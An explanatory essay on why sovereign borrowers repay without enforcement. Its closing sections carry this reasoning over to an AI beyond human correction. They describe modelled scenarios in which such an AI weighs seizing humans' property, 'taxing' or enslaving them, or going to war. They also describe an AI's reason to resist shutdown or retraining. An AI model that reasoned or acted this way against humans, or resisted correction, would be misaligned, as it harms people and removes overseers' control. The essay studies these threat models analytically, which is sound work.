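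This reply makes the theory hard to test. If a settlement without sanctions counts as evidence for a strong threat, it is hard to say what would count against one. The absence of sanctions may also mean that nobody believes the threat. The model requires creditors to gain something from each seizure, since otherwise the debtor would ignore them and pay nothing. In their World Economic Forum column, Bulow and Rogoff accept that whether creditors would bear the costs of obstructing a country's trade is a significant question.

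They therefore defend the sanctions view by its other predictions. If repayment rested on reputation alone, it should not matter who the creditor is. In practice, they argue, countries do better when they owe money to other governments, which have wider aims than getting their money back and may demand little repayment for years. Reputation models also imply that states with volatile incomes can borrow more, as with Eaton and Gersovitz's debt ceiling. With direct sanctions, states with stable incomes can borrow more easily, which is closer to how lenders seem to behave. When economists fit reputation models to real data, they usually have to add a direct penalty for default to explain how much states owe.

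Bulow and Rogoff give most weight to a study of the Argentine case by Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger. When American judges made rulings that were unexpectedly good for NML and its allies, the price of insurance against an Argentine default jumped. If only reputation mattered, the rulings should not have had this effect, so this is good evidence that the law affects whether states default. But the rulings made default more likely, because Argentina refused to pay NML, so they do not show that stronger sanctions increase repayment. Peru's quick settlement in 2000 is better evidence for that.

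The 1930s are harder to explain by sanctions. Bulow and Rogoff point out that Latin American states began to default in 1931, soon after the United States and other countries raised their tariffs. Trade had become less valuable to the debtors, so they had less to lose from sanctions. But almost all of them later settled with their bondholders and paid at least part of what they owed. The United States had given up collecting debts by force, and its courts did not yet make an exception to foreign states' immunity for commercial dealings, so lawsuits like NML's cannot explain why those states paid. Bondholders could still ask their governments to restrict trade.

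## Does a default close the credit markets, and for how long?

States have borrowed again after defaulting, contrary to Eaton and Gersovitz's assumption that nobody ever lends to a defaulter again. Greece has defaulted on its foreign bonds seven times since 1826, Venezuela nine times and Mexico ten, according to *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk*, a digest from the American National Bureau of Economic Research. They could default this often only because people kept lending to them. *The Role of Credit History in Sovereign Bank Lending* (2016) concludes that exclusion from credit markets has essentially never been permanent, and points out that lenders can also punish a defaulter by charging it more to borrow.

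Credit penalties could still deter default if exclusion lasted long enough, or if later loans were small or expensive enough. Their deterrent effect depends on how much worse lenders treat a defaulter than a similar state that paid.

### Studies that found little punishment

Lindert and Morton (1989), in *How Sovereign Debt Has Worked*, followed more than 1,500 foreign bonds that ten governments, including Argentina, Mexico, Russia and Turkey, had outstanding at some time between 1850 and about 1970. Investors asked for about 1.8 percentage points a year more than they could earn on British or American government bonds. After losses from defaults, they earned about 0.4 points more. Argentina's bonds earned almost two points more than British or American bonds, while Russia's earned 1.6 points less. The rates lenders first charged did not predict these differences.

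A country's repayment record would have been a useful guide for lenders. Of the countries that had failed to repay in full at some time between 1880 and 1929, 80% had trouble repaying in the 1930s, compared with 31% of those with a clean record. Yet between 1976 and 1979, banks charged developing countries with a history of default the same premium as those that had always paid. Lindert and Morton found that lenders had punished only a few countries, all of which had defaulted on their own before 1918.

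Countries that defaulted in the 1930s could hardly borrow for years afterwards, but neither could most poor countries that had paid, so the period is less of an exception than it first appears. Eichengreen (1989), in *The U.S. Capital Market and Foreign Lending, 1920–1955*, compared the debts of 32 countries in 1955 with the share of their debt that had been in default in 1935. After allowing for the size of the economy, imports and earlier debt, he found no sign that defaulters had borrowed less. He also found no clear difference in private lending to 18 Latin American countries.

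Lenders had become wary of foreign bonds in general. About two-thirds of the foreign securities that Americans held went into default during the Depression, and even the bonds of Scandinavian borrowers that kept paying fell in price. American purchases of foreign securities were more than 80% lower in real terms in the decade after the Second World War than in the decade after the First. A general refusal to lend cannot deter default, because a state loses its access to credit whether or not it pays.

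Reputation had little chance to show an effect in the post-war decade, though, because private lenders were offering so little that they could hardly favour anyone. Eichengreen found that in the 1920s, when lending was plentiful, they charged the lowest premiums to Scandinavia, the British Commonwealth, small western European countries and some Central American republics that depended on the United States. He took this as evidence that national reputation and politics both affected the price of a loan.

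### Larger losses, longer exclusion

By the 2000s, most economists thought that defaulters could borrow again after about two years at little extra interest. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch 2011, journal version 2013) argued that earlier researchers had measured default too crudely. Most had recorded only whether a state had defaulted, so a short delay in payment counted the same as a 90% loss for creditors.

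Cruces and Trebesch estimated creditors' losses in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1978 and 2010. The average loss was 37%, but half the losses were below 23% or above 53%. American companies that restructured their debts imposed an average loss of 64%, even though courts can enforce corporate debt.

They then looked at interest rates, using monthly bond prices for 47 countries from 1993 to 2010. When they recorded default as yes or no, they got the familiar result that defaulters paid about 2.6 percentage points more in the first year after a restructuring and 1.5 points more in the second, with no clear difference after that. When they used the size of the haircut instead, the effect lasted longer. A haircut of 40% was associated with rates 2.7 points higher in the first year and still almost 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

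Larger haircuts also went with longer exclusion. Across 67 restructurings that each ended a debt crisis, countries with haircuts below 30% took 2.3 years on average to borrow again, and those with larger haircuts took 6.1. More than half the countries with haircuts above 60% were still shut out after ten years. Allowing for income, debt, credit ratings and other differences, a haircut 30 percentage points larger roughly halved a country's chance of returning in any given year. A drop from 40% to 20%, for example, would raise the expected wait from two and a half years to five.

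Averaging mild and severe defaults together probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Eichengreen measured severity by the share of a country's debt in default and still found no effect. That share is not the same as creditors' final loss, but the two should be related. The studies also cover different periods. Cruces and Trebesch studied bond markets that were open to many developing countries, while Eichengreen studied a decade in which they were almost closed, so lenders had little opportunity to treat defaulters worse than other countries.

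Countries in the worst condition may impose the largest losses on lenders and then struggle to borrow because they are still in bad condition, rather than because of the losses. Cruces and Trebesch controlled for many differences between countries and got similar results when they left out the poorest indebted ones. They accept that they may have missed some differences, and that they cannot tell whether lenders were punishing defaulters, had lost trust in them, or neither.

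### Borrowing while in default

Most studies of exclusion counted a country as back in the market only when it had taken a new loan or sold a bond and its total debt to foreign private creditors had risen. This test misses countries that borrow less than they repay. If a state repays 5 to old creditors and borrows 3 from new ones, its debt falls by 2, so it appears to be shut out even though it borrowed that year.

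*Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) avoids this problem by using confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds. The records cover public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2020 and identify 1,886 private lenders. The paper counts a country as having regained access when its debt to any single private creditor rises.

In the 1980s, banks often lent a state just enough to pay the interest it owed them, which kept the old loan going but gave the state no money to spend. So Graf von Luckner and Horn also tried stricter definitions, including one that counts only loans from lenders the state owed nothing. The waits in the table run from the date of default.

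| What counts as borrowing again | Median wait | Share of defaulters within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Debt to any one private creditor rises | 9 months | 61% |
| Debt to any one private creditor more than doubles | 12 months | 52% |
| A creditor with no existing claim lends | 14 months | 45% |
| The state borrows and its total private debt rises | 36 months | 18% |

More than three-quarters of defaulters borrowed again before reaching a final settlement with their old creditors. Ecuador, for example, defaulted in 1999. Its total debt to private creditors fell for six years in a row, but loan records show new lending throughout, some of it from banks that had never lent to Ecuador before. In 2003 and 2004, Deutsche Bank and the Spanish bank BBVA led loans of close to $100 million to the country, though economists had usually dated its return to the market to 2005.

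Some countries, including Mauritania, Madagascar and Guinea, remained shut out for a decade or more. These long exclusions often followed very large losses for creditors, such as 90% in Mauritania, which fits what Cruces and Trebesch found.

Default still reduced lending to countries that could borrow. More than half of a defaulter's private creditors never lent to it again. New credit was 53% lower on average, and about 90% lower in the fourth year after default. Lending took more than a decade to recover fully. Bond investors stayed away for especially long, so governments relied more on lenders that specialise in troubled states. Interest rates rose only moderately, which suggests that defaulters suffer mostly by borrowing less. Some of the fall in borrowing, though, may reflect the economic crises that often come with default.

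The records end in 2020, the year Zambia defaulted. Sri Lanka and Ghana defaulted in 2022, and all three countries restructured their international bonds in 2024. If they follow the earlier pattern, their credit will not fully recover until the 2030s, so it is too early to tell whether these defaults have done more harm than earlier ones.

### How lenders judge a borrower

The political scientist Michael Tomz offers a reason why lenders might punish some defaults and overlook others. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of sovereign lending, he assumes that governments differ in how willing they are to pay and that lenders have to work this out from what governments do. *Debt Default and History*, a review of the book, describes some of the types of borrower he distinguishes. "Stalwarts" always pay, "fair-weather" borrowers pay when times are good,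 and "lemons", the worst borrowers, may default even in good times.

A government changes its reputation by doing something lenders did not expect. Suppose lenders think a new borrower is equally likely to be a stalwart, who always pays, or a fair-weather payer. If it pays in a boom, they learn nothing about its type, because both types would have paid. If it pays in a slump, when a fair-weather payer has only a 20% chance of paying, the probability that it is a stalwart rises from 50% to about 83%. New borrowers should therefore face worse terms until they have shown how they behave, and Tomz tests this by comparing how lenders treated new and seasoned borrowers.

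This helps explain Lindert and Morton's findings. Lenders have little reason to think worse of a known fair-weather payer that defaults in a worldwide depression. They have much more reason to think worse of a country that defaults alone, and those were the defaulters they punished before 1918. The theory explains less well why lenders in the 1970s charged the same premium to countries with very different repayment records.

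Tomz also tests whether military force, trade sanctions or collective retaliation by lenders can explain repayment. According to Gersovitz (2009), in *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz concludes that debtors sought a good reputation so that they could borrow again, and that military and trade sanctions did little to sustain lending. This conflicts with Mitchener and Weidenmier's finding that the risk of default fell sharply after foreign intervention. Both findings could hold if intervention reduced the risk in the few countries that suffered it but was too rare to deter the others from defaulting.

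### Why do investors keep lending to repeat defaulters?

Investors may remember earlier defaults and still lend because the average return makes up for the losses. Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch studied the prices of foreign-currency government bonds in London and New York since 1815. According to the NBER digest, they found that these bonds returned an average of about 7% a year after inflation, even with the defaults, which was roughly four points more than British or American government bonds paid.

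That is a much larger premium than Lindert and Morton found. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Lindert and Morton followed ten governments' bonds from issue to settlement, while Meyer and her colleagues used market prices for many more countries. An investor who buys a bond cheaply after a default can earn a high return even if the original buyer lost money.

High interest rates are also a weaker punishment than they seem. If the extra interest only covers the risk of default, the borrower pays no more on average than it would on safe loans, because it sometimes pays nothing. It pays more on average only if lenders overestimate the risk or demand extra for bearing it. A government that has decided to repay from now on does lose, because until lenders believe it, they charge it for a risk that no longer exists.

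### Borrowers that creditors could not punish

A defaulter usually risks both sanctions and the loss of credit, so their effects are hard to separate. The American states of the 1840s help to separate them because foreign creditors had almost no way to sanction those states. The states had borrowed heavily to build canals and railways and to found banks, and much of the money came from British investors. In the early 1840s, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted.

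The American constitution protected the states from lawsuits by foreigners. It also left trade policy and defence to the federal government, so Britain could not easily have punished Pennsylvania without quarrelling with the whole country. Most of the states that defaulted still resumed payment and eventually repaid most or all of what they owed, though Mississippi and Florida repudiated their debts. In *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, William English (1996) concluded that the states repaid mainly to keep their access to credit. Cole and Kehoe's Minneapolis Fed article cites his view that the historical evidence for direct sanctions is weak.

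This is strong evidence against the claim that only sanctions can support lending, but weaker evidence that the wish to borrow was enough by itself. Some of the states' own citizens held their bonds, and the states needed investors and businesses to trust them in other ways, so their general reputation could have mattered too.

Philip II of Spain, whom no court could force to repay, suspended payments to his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, and borrowed again each time. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth (2011), in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, explain this by the behaviour of his lenders, most of them Genoese families who often lent together. After the default of 1575, the lenders refused him new loans until he settled with them in 1577. He needed these lenders badly because they also moved his money to the army in Flanders, where unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp in 1576.

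A few bankers who acted together could therefore make a king come to terms just by refusing to lend. Kletzer and Wright's model relies on similar loyalty among lenders. But Philip, unlike the small country in Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, could not choose among many competing banks. Modern defaulters are closer to the theorem in this respect, since almost half of them find a new lender within a year.

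### Distrust, or fear of seizure?

Lenders may refuse a defaulter because they distrust it or because its old creditors could seize the new money. Bulow and Rogoff give the second explanation. In 1988 they cited the findings of Eichengreen and of Lindert and Morton as evidence that a country's payment record had little effect on its ability to borrow. They also cited older histories showing that defaulters typically had to settle before they could get new loans. Signing a settlement should not by itself improve a state's reputation, but it does end the old creditors' power to interfere.

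Loan records show that most defaulters borrowed again before they settled, which complicates this picture. Fear of seizure could still explain which lenders stayed away. Governments sell bonds publicly, often in New York or London, so old creditors can find out where the payments will pass. Payments on a loan from a single bank are much harder to trace. This would help explain why bond markets stay closed after banks have begun to lend, and it fits the evidence that lawsuits reduce borrowing. Another possible reason is that bondholders are more distrustful than a bank that knows the government well.

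The period after a settlement is more informative, because few old creditors still have claims to enforce, apart from any that refused the deal. Countries take about 3.75 years on average to settle, yet new credit remains low for more than a decade. The higher interest rates that Cruces and Trebesch measured also came after restructurings that had ended the default. Fear of seizure is therefore a good explanation for some of the exclusion before a settlement, but distrust or lasting economic weakness must explain most of what comes later.

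Bulow and Rogoff advise governments to take whatever debt forgiveness creditors will grant. This is riskier than it sounds, because if new lenders judge a government by how much earlier ones lost, a larger haircut now may mean worse borrowing terms for years.

### Is the lost credit large enough to make states repay?

Higher interest rates after a default look too small to explain on their own why states repay. A government that owes 100 and gets a 40% haircut saves 40 and still owes 60. If it then had to pay 2.7 percentage points more on the whole 60 for seven years, a harsher penalty than Cruces and Trebesch found, the extra interest would come to about 11.

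Reduced lending is the larger penalty, but it may not be enough to explain repayment either. Graf von Luckner and Horn calculate that, in standard models, exclusion as short as they find could not support the debts that states actually have. For example, if the state whose income alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 defaults in a good year and is shut out for nine months, it can borrow again in the next bad year, so it loses nothing from the exclusion.

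Suppose instead that lenders halve the state's loans for ten years, from 0.20 to 0.10, and that the state cannot save. With a discount factor of 0.95, its gain from default is about five times its loss. Even if lenders halved its loans permanently, the gain would be about twice the loss, because half the usual loan still gives the state about three-quarters of the benefit.

The loss would be greater if a disaster struck in the fourth year, when new credit is typically down by 90%, and smaller if the state could save. A fall in lending of the size seen since 1970 would not give this state enough reason to repay unless default also hurt it in some other way.

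## Would a state repay even if foreigners could do nothing?

A default can hurt a country even if its foreign creditors do nothing, because the government also owes money to its own citizens and banks. When Russia defaulted in 1998, its banks lost heavily on their large holdings of government bonds. Those losses and the fall of the rouble caused the financial sector to collapse. Defaults in Ecuador, Pakistan, Ukraine and Argentina in the same period also caused heavy bank losses and large falls in lending. *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions* (Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi, 2014) argues that the wish to avoid this kind of damage can be enough to make a government repay.

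### How a default damages banks

A bank invests its own capital together with money it borrows from depositors. In the model, depositors can recover a share α of a failed bank's revenue through the courts, so they lend only as much as that share would cover. If a project returns A for each unit invested and depositors could earn no interest elsewhere, each unit of capital allows the bank to invest

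1 / (1 − αA).

Suppose A is 1.2. A bank that loses 10 of capital then has to cut its investment by about 14 if depositors can recover a quarter of the revenue, and by 25 if they can recover half. Better legal protection for lenders therefore makes a default more damaging, because it lets banks borrow more against each unit of capital.

The government weighs this damage against what the country keeps by not paying foreigners. Write F for the debt that foreigners hold and N for the banks' loss on their bonds, less the taxes they save because the government no longer has to pay. A government that cares about its citizens' total income repays if

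F ≤ (A − 1)N / (1 − αA).

Suppose a government owes 100, of which foreigners hold 20, domestic banks 70 and other citizens 10. The banks would pay 20 of the taxes needed to repay the debt, so a default costs them a net 50. If depositors can recover half of a bank's revenue, a default costs the country 25 in profits from abandoned projects and saves it only the 20 owed to foreigners, so the government repays. If depositors can recover only a quarter, the lost profits are about 14, so the government defaults.

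The damage also depends on how good the projects are. In a slump, when investment earns nothing extra, the country loses nothing by cutting it, so the government defaults. Banks therefore have a reason to hold the bonds, which pay out in good times, when banks most want money to invest. In practice, banks also use the bonds as collateral, and governments sometimes force them to buy bonds. Between 2001 and 2003, government debt made up 11.8% of banks' assets on average, but 1.3% in Malaysia and 50.8% in Turkey.

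A government would prefer to default only on foreigners, or to default on everyone and then compensate its banks. If the government in the example could cover 40% of its banks' losses from general taxation, the cost of default would fall from 25 to about 14, and it would default. But a government in default can rarely borrow enough to rescue a whole banking system. Defaulting only on foreigners is also difficult.

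### Foreigners can sell their bonds

Most models of sovereign debt assume that a foreigner who buys a bond holds it until it falls due. *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (Broner, Martin and Ventura, 2010) drops this assumption. Suppose foreigners hold bonds worth 100, and everyone expects the government to pay its own citizens but not foreigners.

1. Foreigners expect to get nothing if they keep the bonds, so they will sell at any price.
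2. A citizen who buys the bonds for 60 expects to make 40. Citizens compete to buy them, and the price rises to 100.
3. When the bonds fall due, citizens own all of them. A default would no longer make the country richer. It would only take money from citizens who had just spent theirs on bonds and give it to other taxpayers. A government that cares equally about its citizens does not want this, so it pays.

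Foreigners can foresee all this, so they are willing to lend even though they have no way to punish a default.

The citizens would do better as a group if none of them bought the bonds, because the government would then default and taxpayers would save 100. But each small buyer can make a profit and has almost no effect on whether the government defaults, so they all buy. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Their buying costs the country money when the bonds fall due, but it also allowed the country to borrow in the first place.

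The argument requires citizens to trust their government. If they expect it to pay nobody, they will not buy the bonds, and foreigners who foresee this will not lend. Citizens also need enough money. If they can raise only 60 between them, foreigners get at most 60 for bonds worth 100. Finally, citizens have to compete with one another for the bonds. A single bank buying on behalf of the whole country would offer nothing, because any price it paid would be money leaving the country.

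A government can also destroy the market before foreigners sell by announcing early enough that it will pay nobody. But it then has to default on its own citizens and banks too, which causes the damage that Gennaioli and colleagues describe. Foreigners can protect themselves by holding long-term bonds, which they can sell years before the government has to decide whether to repay.

Capital controls, which restrict payments abroad, let a government target foreign creditors more selectively because they can stop citizens from buying the bonds back. Broner and colleagues cite a study by Federico Sturzenegger and Jeromin Zettelmeyer, who found that recent defaulters had generally treated foreign and domestic creditors alike. Foreigners did worse in only two cases, and in at least one of them, Ukraine, the government had imposed severe capital controls. Such controls can also stop companies from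 paying for imports, which could help explain why a defaulter's trade falls with all countries, not just its creditors.

Tomz found that emerging markets with both bonds and bank loans defaulted much more often on the loans, which are harder to resell. This fits the theory, but governments may also default more often on loans because it is easier to renegotiate with a few banks than with thousands of bondholders. The most direct test would track who buys a country's bonds as a default approaches, but Broner and colleagues could not find detailed enough data.

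The theory explains why a government that means to pay its citizens may end up paying foreigners too. It explains much less about why a government would pay its citizens. One plausible reason is that a default would damage banks.

### What happens to credit after a default

Gennaioli and colleagues tested their account with data on rich and emerging economies from 1980 to 2005, a period with 110 defaults in 81 countries. Credit to companies and households grew by 0.32% of GDP in the year after a default, compared with 2.39% in other years.

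They then compared 46 countries, allowing for earlier banking crises, growth, inflation, investors' view of the risk of default and lasting differences between countries. A default was associated with a fall in credit of 2.5% of GDP. The fall was larger where banks held more government bonds, though this result rests on only 22 defaults and is statistically weak. There is stronger evidence that the fall was larger where creditors had stronger legal rights, by a further 3.8% of GDP for each extra point on a scale from zero to four.

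Governments also defaulted less often in countries where banks held more bonds or creditors had stronger rights, as the model predicts. But banks may sell their bonds when they expect a default, which would also explain the link between bondholdings and default. Gennaioli and colleagues accept that their data cannot fully establish what causes what.

Banking crises can cause defaults as well as follow them. In Ireland, the government took on its banks' debts and came close to being unable to pay its own. In the data from 1980 to 2005, a banking crisis came before 30 of the 110 defaults. In 44, the crisis began in the same year as the default or later, and in 36 there was no banking crisis. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza had already found that defaults and banking crises tend to occur together, but that alone does not show which one causes the damage.

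### Do defaults cause recessions, or recessions defaults?

The same problem affects estimates of lost output. Governments usually default when the economy is already getting worse, so some of the losses that follow would have happened anyway. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Hébert and Schreger, 2016) summarises two studies that seem to disagree. Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Panizza used quarterly figures and found that output generally falls before a default and that recovery tends to begin with the default. Nils Gornemann found that output stays lower for a long time after a default.

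Both could be right. If output falls from 100 to 92 before a default and then recovers to 95, the economy is growing but is still poorer than it was. The early fall may even be an effect of the default, if companies stop investing and savers move their money abroad because they see it coming. Or it may be an ordinary recession that caused the default. Quarterly figures alone are not enough to tell which.

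Hébert and Schreger used the American court rulings in NML's case against Argentina as events that made a default more likely without the economy getting worse. The judges had no private information about the Argentine economy. Argentine companies were legally separate from the government, so the government's creditors could not seize the companies' assets. If a ruling for NML made Argentine shares fall, it was probably because investors expected a default to hurt the companies.

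They studied 15 rulings between 2011 and 2014. They measured the risk of default by the price of insurance against it, and the effect on companies mainly by the prices of Argentine shares traded in the United States. When a ruling raised the probability of default by ten percentage points, these shares lost about 6% of their value. The probability rose from about 40% in January 2011 to 100% in July 2014, which implies that the rising risk of default reduced the companies' value by about 30%.

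This is the best evidence that a default damages the economy and doesn't just accompany a recession. But only twelve Argentine companies had shares on American exchanges, and share prices measure expected profits, not wages or output. In a 2015 draft, Hébert and Schreger estimated that a completely unexpected default would reduce the present value of output growth by 5.9% to 10.9%. The abstracts of the 2016 and 2017 versions don't repeat this estimate, so it deserves less weight.

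The study also measures the whole cost of default, including the effects of anything foreigners did. Exporters and foreign-owned companies seem to have suffered more than other companies, which lost trade or a damaged reputation could explain as well as trouble at home. Banks seem to have suffered more too, as Gennaioli and colleagues would expect, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Argentina's default was also unusual, because a court had stopped the government from paying creditors it wanted to pay.

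### Who bears the damage?

Ministers decide whether to default, so damage to the economy deters them only if they care about it or expect to suffer for it. They may lose office if voters blame them for lost savings or jobs. In 2015 Argentines narrowly elected a president who had promised to settle with the remaining holdout creditors. One close election is weak evidence that voters punish default, since they had many other things to consider. Defying foreign creditors can also be popular, and the previous government had called the holdouts "vultures".

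An actor may keep an agreement because breaking it would damage a system the actor depends on, as a government depends on its country's banks. Nobody has to threaten the actor, agree on a punishment or remember the breach. The same motive could apply to an AI that relied on the same property rights as humans. It disappears if the actor can shield itself from the damage, as a government does when it rescues its banks or stops its citizens from buying bonds back.

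It is also weak if the actor has little to lose. Gennaioli and colleagues' estimates suggest that default did not reduce credit in countries that scored zero or one for creditors' rights, and may have increased it slightly. Their governments would need some other reason to repay.

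## Would an AI beyond correction gain enough from trade to keep dealing with humans?

The test for a borrowing state can also apply to an AI beyond correction. The AI is the debtor, because nobody can force it to keep its agreements, and humans are the creditors. If it breaks its agreements, it gains whatever it can seize but loses whatever people would have kept producing for it, such as metals, computer chips or repairs.

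The main difference between a state and such an AI is that a state cannot get rid of its creditors or replace everything they supply. When Argentina defaulted, the banks in New York stayed in business, and Argentina still needed foreign companies for goods it could not make at home. An AI might be able to kill the people it dealt with, take what they owned and eventually produce everything they had supplied. Its loss from breaking an agreement would therefore depend on how hard humans are to replace.

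*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) works out when such an AI would hold back. Thompson imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. He first assumes that humans can still punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

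### Humans who can punish the AI or leave it

At first the AI is not yet beyond correction, because humans can punish it if it steals the zinc instead of buying it. They can fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If they would lose 20 from a theft and 5 from punishing it, they punish, so the AI buys. If they would lose 30 from punishing it, they do nothing, so the AI steals. Bulow and Rogoff's creditors face the same choice when they decide whether to obstruct a defaulter's trade.

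Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has rivals, equally strong AIs that control other areas. Humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If the local AI steals everything, the humans leave for good, so it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay.

In Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, foreign investors compete for the debtor's business, so a debtor that defaults can do without its old lenders. Competition among AIs instead protects the human creditors, who can leave the worst AIs and deal with others. This protection disappears if the AIs collude or if one becomes much stronger than the rest.

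In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short online posts, Barnett thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He expects AIs that do not share human goals to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. If he is right, an AI beyond correction may never exist, but his argument is less useful for predicting what one would do if it did.

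### A share every year, or everything at once

In Thompson's next case, a single AI dominates and humans cannot leave. It can seize everything they have at once, or it can "tax" them by taking a share each year small enough that they still have reason to produce. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied rulers with an "encompassing interest" in their subjects' output. Such a ruler is poorer when its subjects are poorer, so it has a reason not to ruin them.

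Write S for the AI's gain in the year it seizes everything, T for its yearly gain from taking a share, and s for its yearly gain after a seizure. With discount factor δ, taking a share for ever is worth T / (1 − δ), while seizing everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI takes a share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

This is another form of the general test for keeping an agreement. An AI that seizes everything gains an extra S − T now and loses T − s in every later year. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, but s is then what it can still take after people have moved away.

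Suppose S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1. If the AI seizes, it gains 6 now but loses 3 in every later year, so it takes a share instead if its discount factor is at least 0.67.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the near future, so that they are less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason than a patient one to seize everything at once.

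A long-lived AI could still behave like an impatient one if its resources grow fast. Even if it doesn't care when it gets its paperclips, it has a reason to want resources early, because it can use them to build more factories. If its resources grow by 50% a year, one unit now becomes 1.5 units next year, so it will value a unit that arrives next year at only 1/1.5, or about 0.67, of a unit today. Thompson doesn't consider this effect.

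The table keeps S at 10 and T at 4 and varies what the AI gets after a seizure. For an AI that cares only about how much it ends up with, the last column gives the fastest growth in the AI's own resources at which it would still choose to take a share.

| Yearly gain after a seizure | Lowest discount factor for taking a share | Fastest growth for taking a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
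| 2 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 4 | None | None |

In Thompson's model, s is what the AI can still take from people who have lost everything and have little reason to work. But an AI that seized their mines, land and power stations could also run these itself, and s would then include what its machines produced there. If s reaches 4, the AI loses nothing in later years by seizing, so no amount of patience will make it hold back.

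Even when the AI takes less than it could, it does not deal fairly. Thompson assumes that it gains less by buying zinc at the market price than by robbing people it has already ruined. Under that assumption, the AI never trades, whether or not it has rivals, and humans can only hope that it will take less. Thompson calls this AI a "rational autocrat" and applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if that raised their output enough.

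He adds that the AI might promise to limit what it takes so that people would invest more, as some rulers have done. Like a sovereign borrower's promise to repay, this promise would have to be self-enforcing.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is a single encounter, in which the AI has no future income from these humans to protect. It would take any surplus zinc they had produced, and because they foresee this, they produce only enough for their own needs. The AI can then take the little they have, ignore them, or pay them now to produce more zinc for it later.

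Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the AI after payment, and the AI would gain 4 by ignoring the humans and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if it values a gain at the time of delivery at 80% or more of the same gain now. The humans deliver because the AI would otherwise seize what they have. Thompson bases this case on the economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

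In this case the AI lends to humans and can enforce its claim. The AI is like a state after default, which can still buy a cash-in-advance contract because the seller does not have to trust it. So the case shows how humans could sell to an AI they did not trust, but it gives no reason to think the AI would keep a promise.

Under Thompson's payoffs, humans do better in this case than under a monopolist, provided the AI is patient enough to pay, because they receive a price for their zinc and don't lose a share of it. Thompson nevertheless describes this case as the bleakest for humans.

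The result depends on humans being able to refuse to work. An AI that could force them to produce, as in Thompson's discussion of slavery, would not have to pay them. Thompson also assumes that an AI that does not want to trade will leave people alone with what they need to live, but an AI that wanted their land would have no reason to leave them alone.

### Would many small contracts keep the peace?

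*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with an AI that is dangerous but could still lose a war against humans. Current law lets the company that owns the AI switch it off or retrain it if it pursues the wrong goals. This gives the AI a reason to resist and humans a reason to strike first.

They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks while the other does not gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

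A contract not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could deal with a breach. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than a successful attack.

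This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but if the AI discounts the future heavily enough, no number of exchanges is enough. With a discount factor of δ from one exchange to the next, all future trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one exchange a day, that is a yearly factor of about 0.80, which a patient AI could easily meet. With one exchange a year and a discount factor of 0.95, trade is never worth more than 60. These numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein envisage billions of contracts. Still, future trade has to be worth a lot compared with what the AI could seize, as in Thompson's model.

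Both sides also have to expect peace. Even when trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. And if both can foresee a date after which trade will no longer pay, they have reason to fight before then. Salib accepted this in a 2025 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (episode 44). The same problem prevents lending when everyone knows the date of the last loan.

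Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. For example, Saumitra Jha found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But each community could hurt the other, so this is weak evidence about an AI that humans couldn't hurt.

Their argument depends heavily on fear of war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. But if the AI had a 99% chance of winning and war destroyed only 2% of resources, it could expect about 97% from attacking. It would then accept less than 97% only if living humans were worth something to it.

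Salib conceded in the interview with Filan that an AI with nothing to fear from humans may no longer do better by leaving them alone than by going to war with them. He treated the value of keeping humans around for trade as a separate question. In the article, Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights make no difference to an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from trading with them.

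They therefore propose measures to stop an AI from reaching that point. The law could forbid it to invest in weapons or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if it attacked. These measures might keep a weaker AI subject to the courts. An AI beyond correction could ignore the courts, so only the value of future trade could restrain it.

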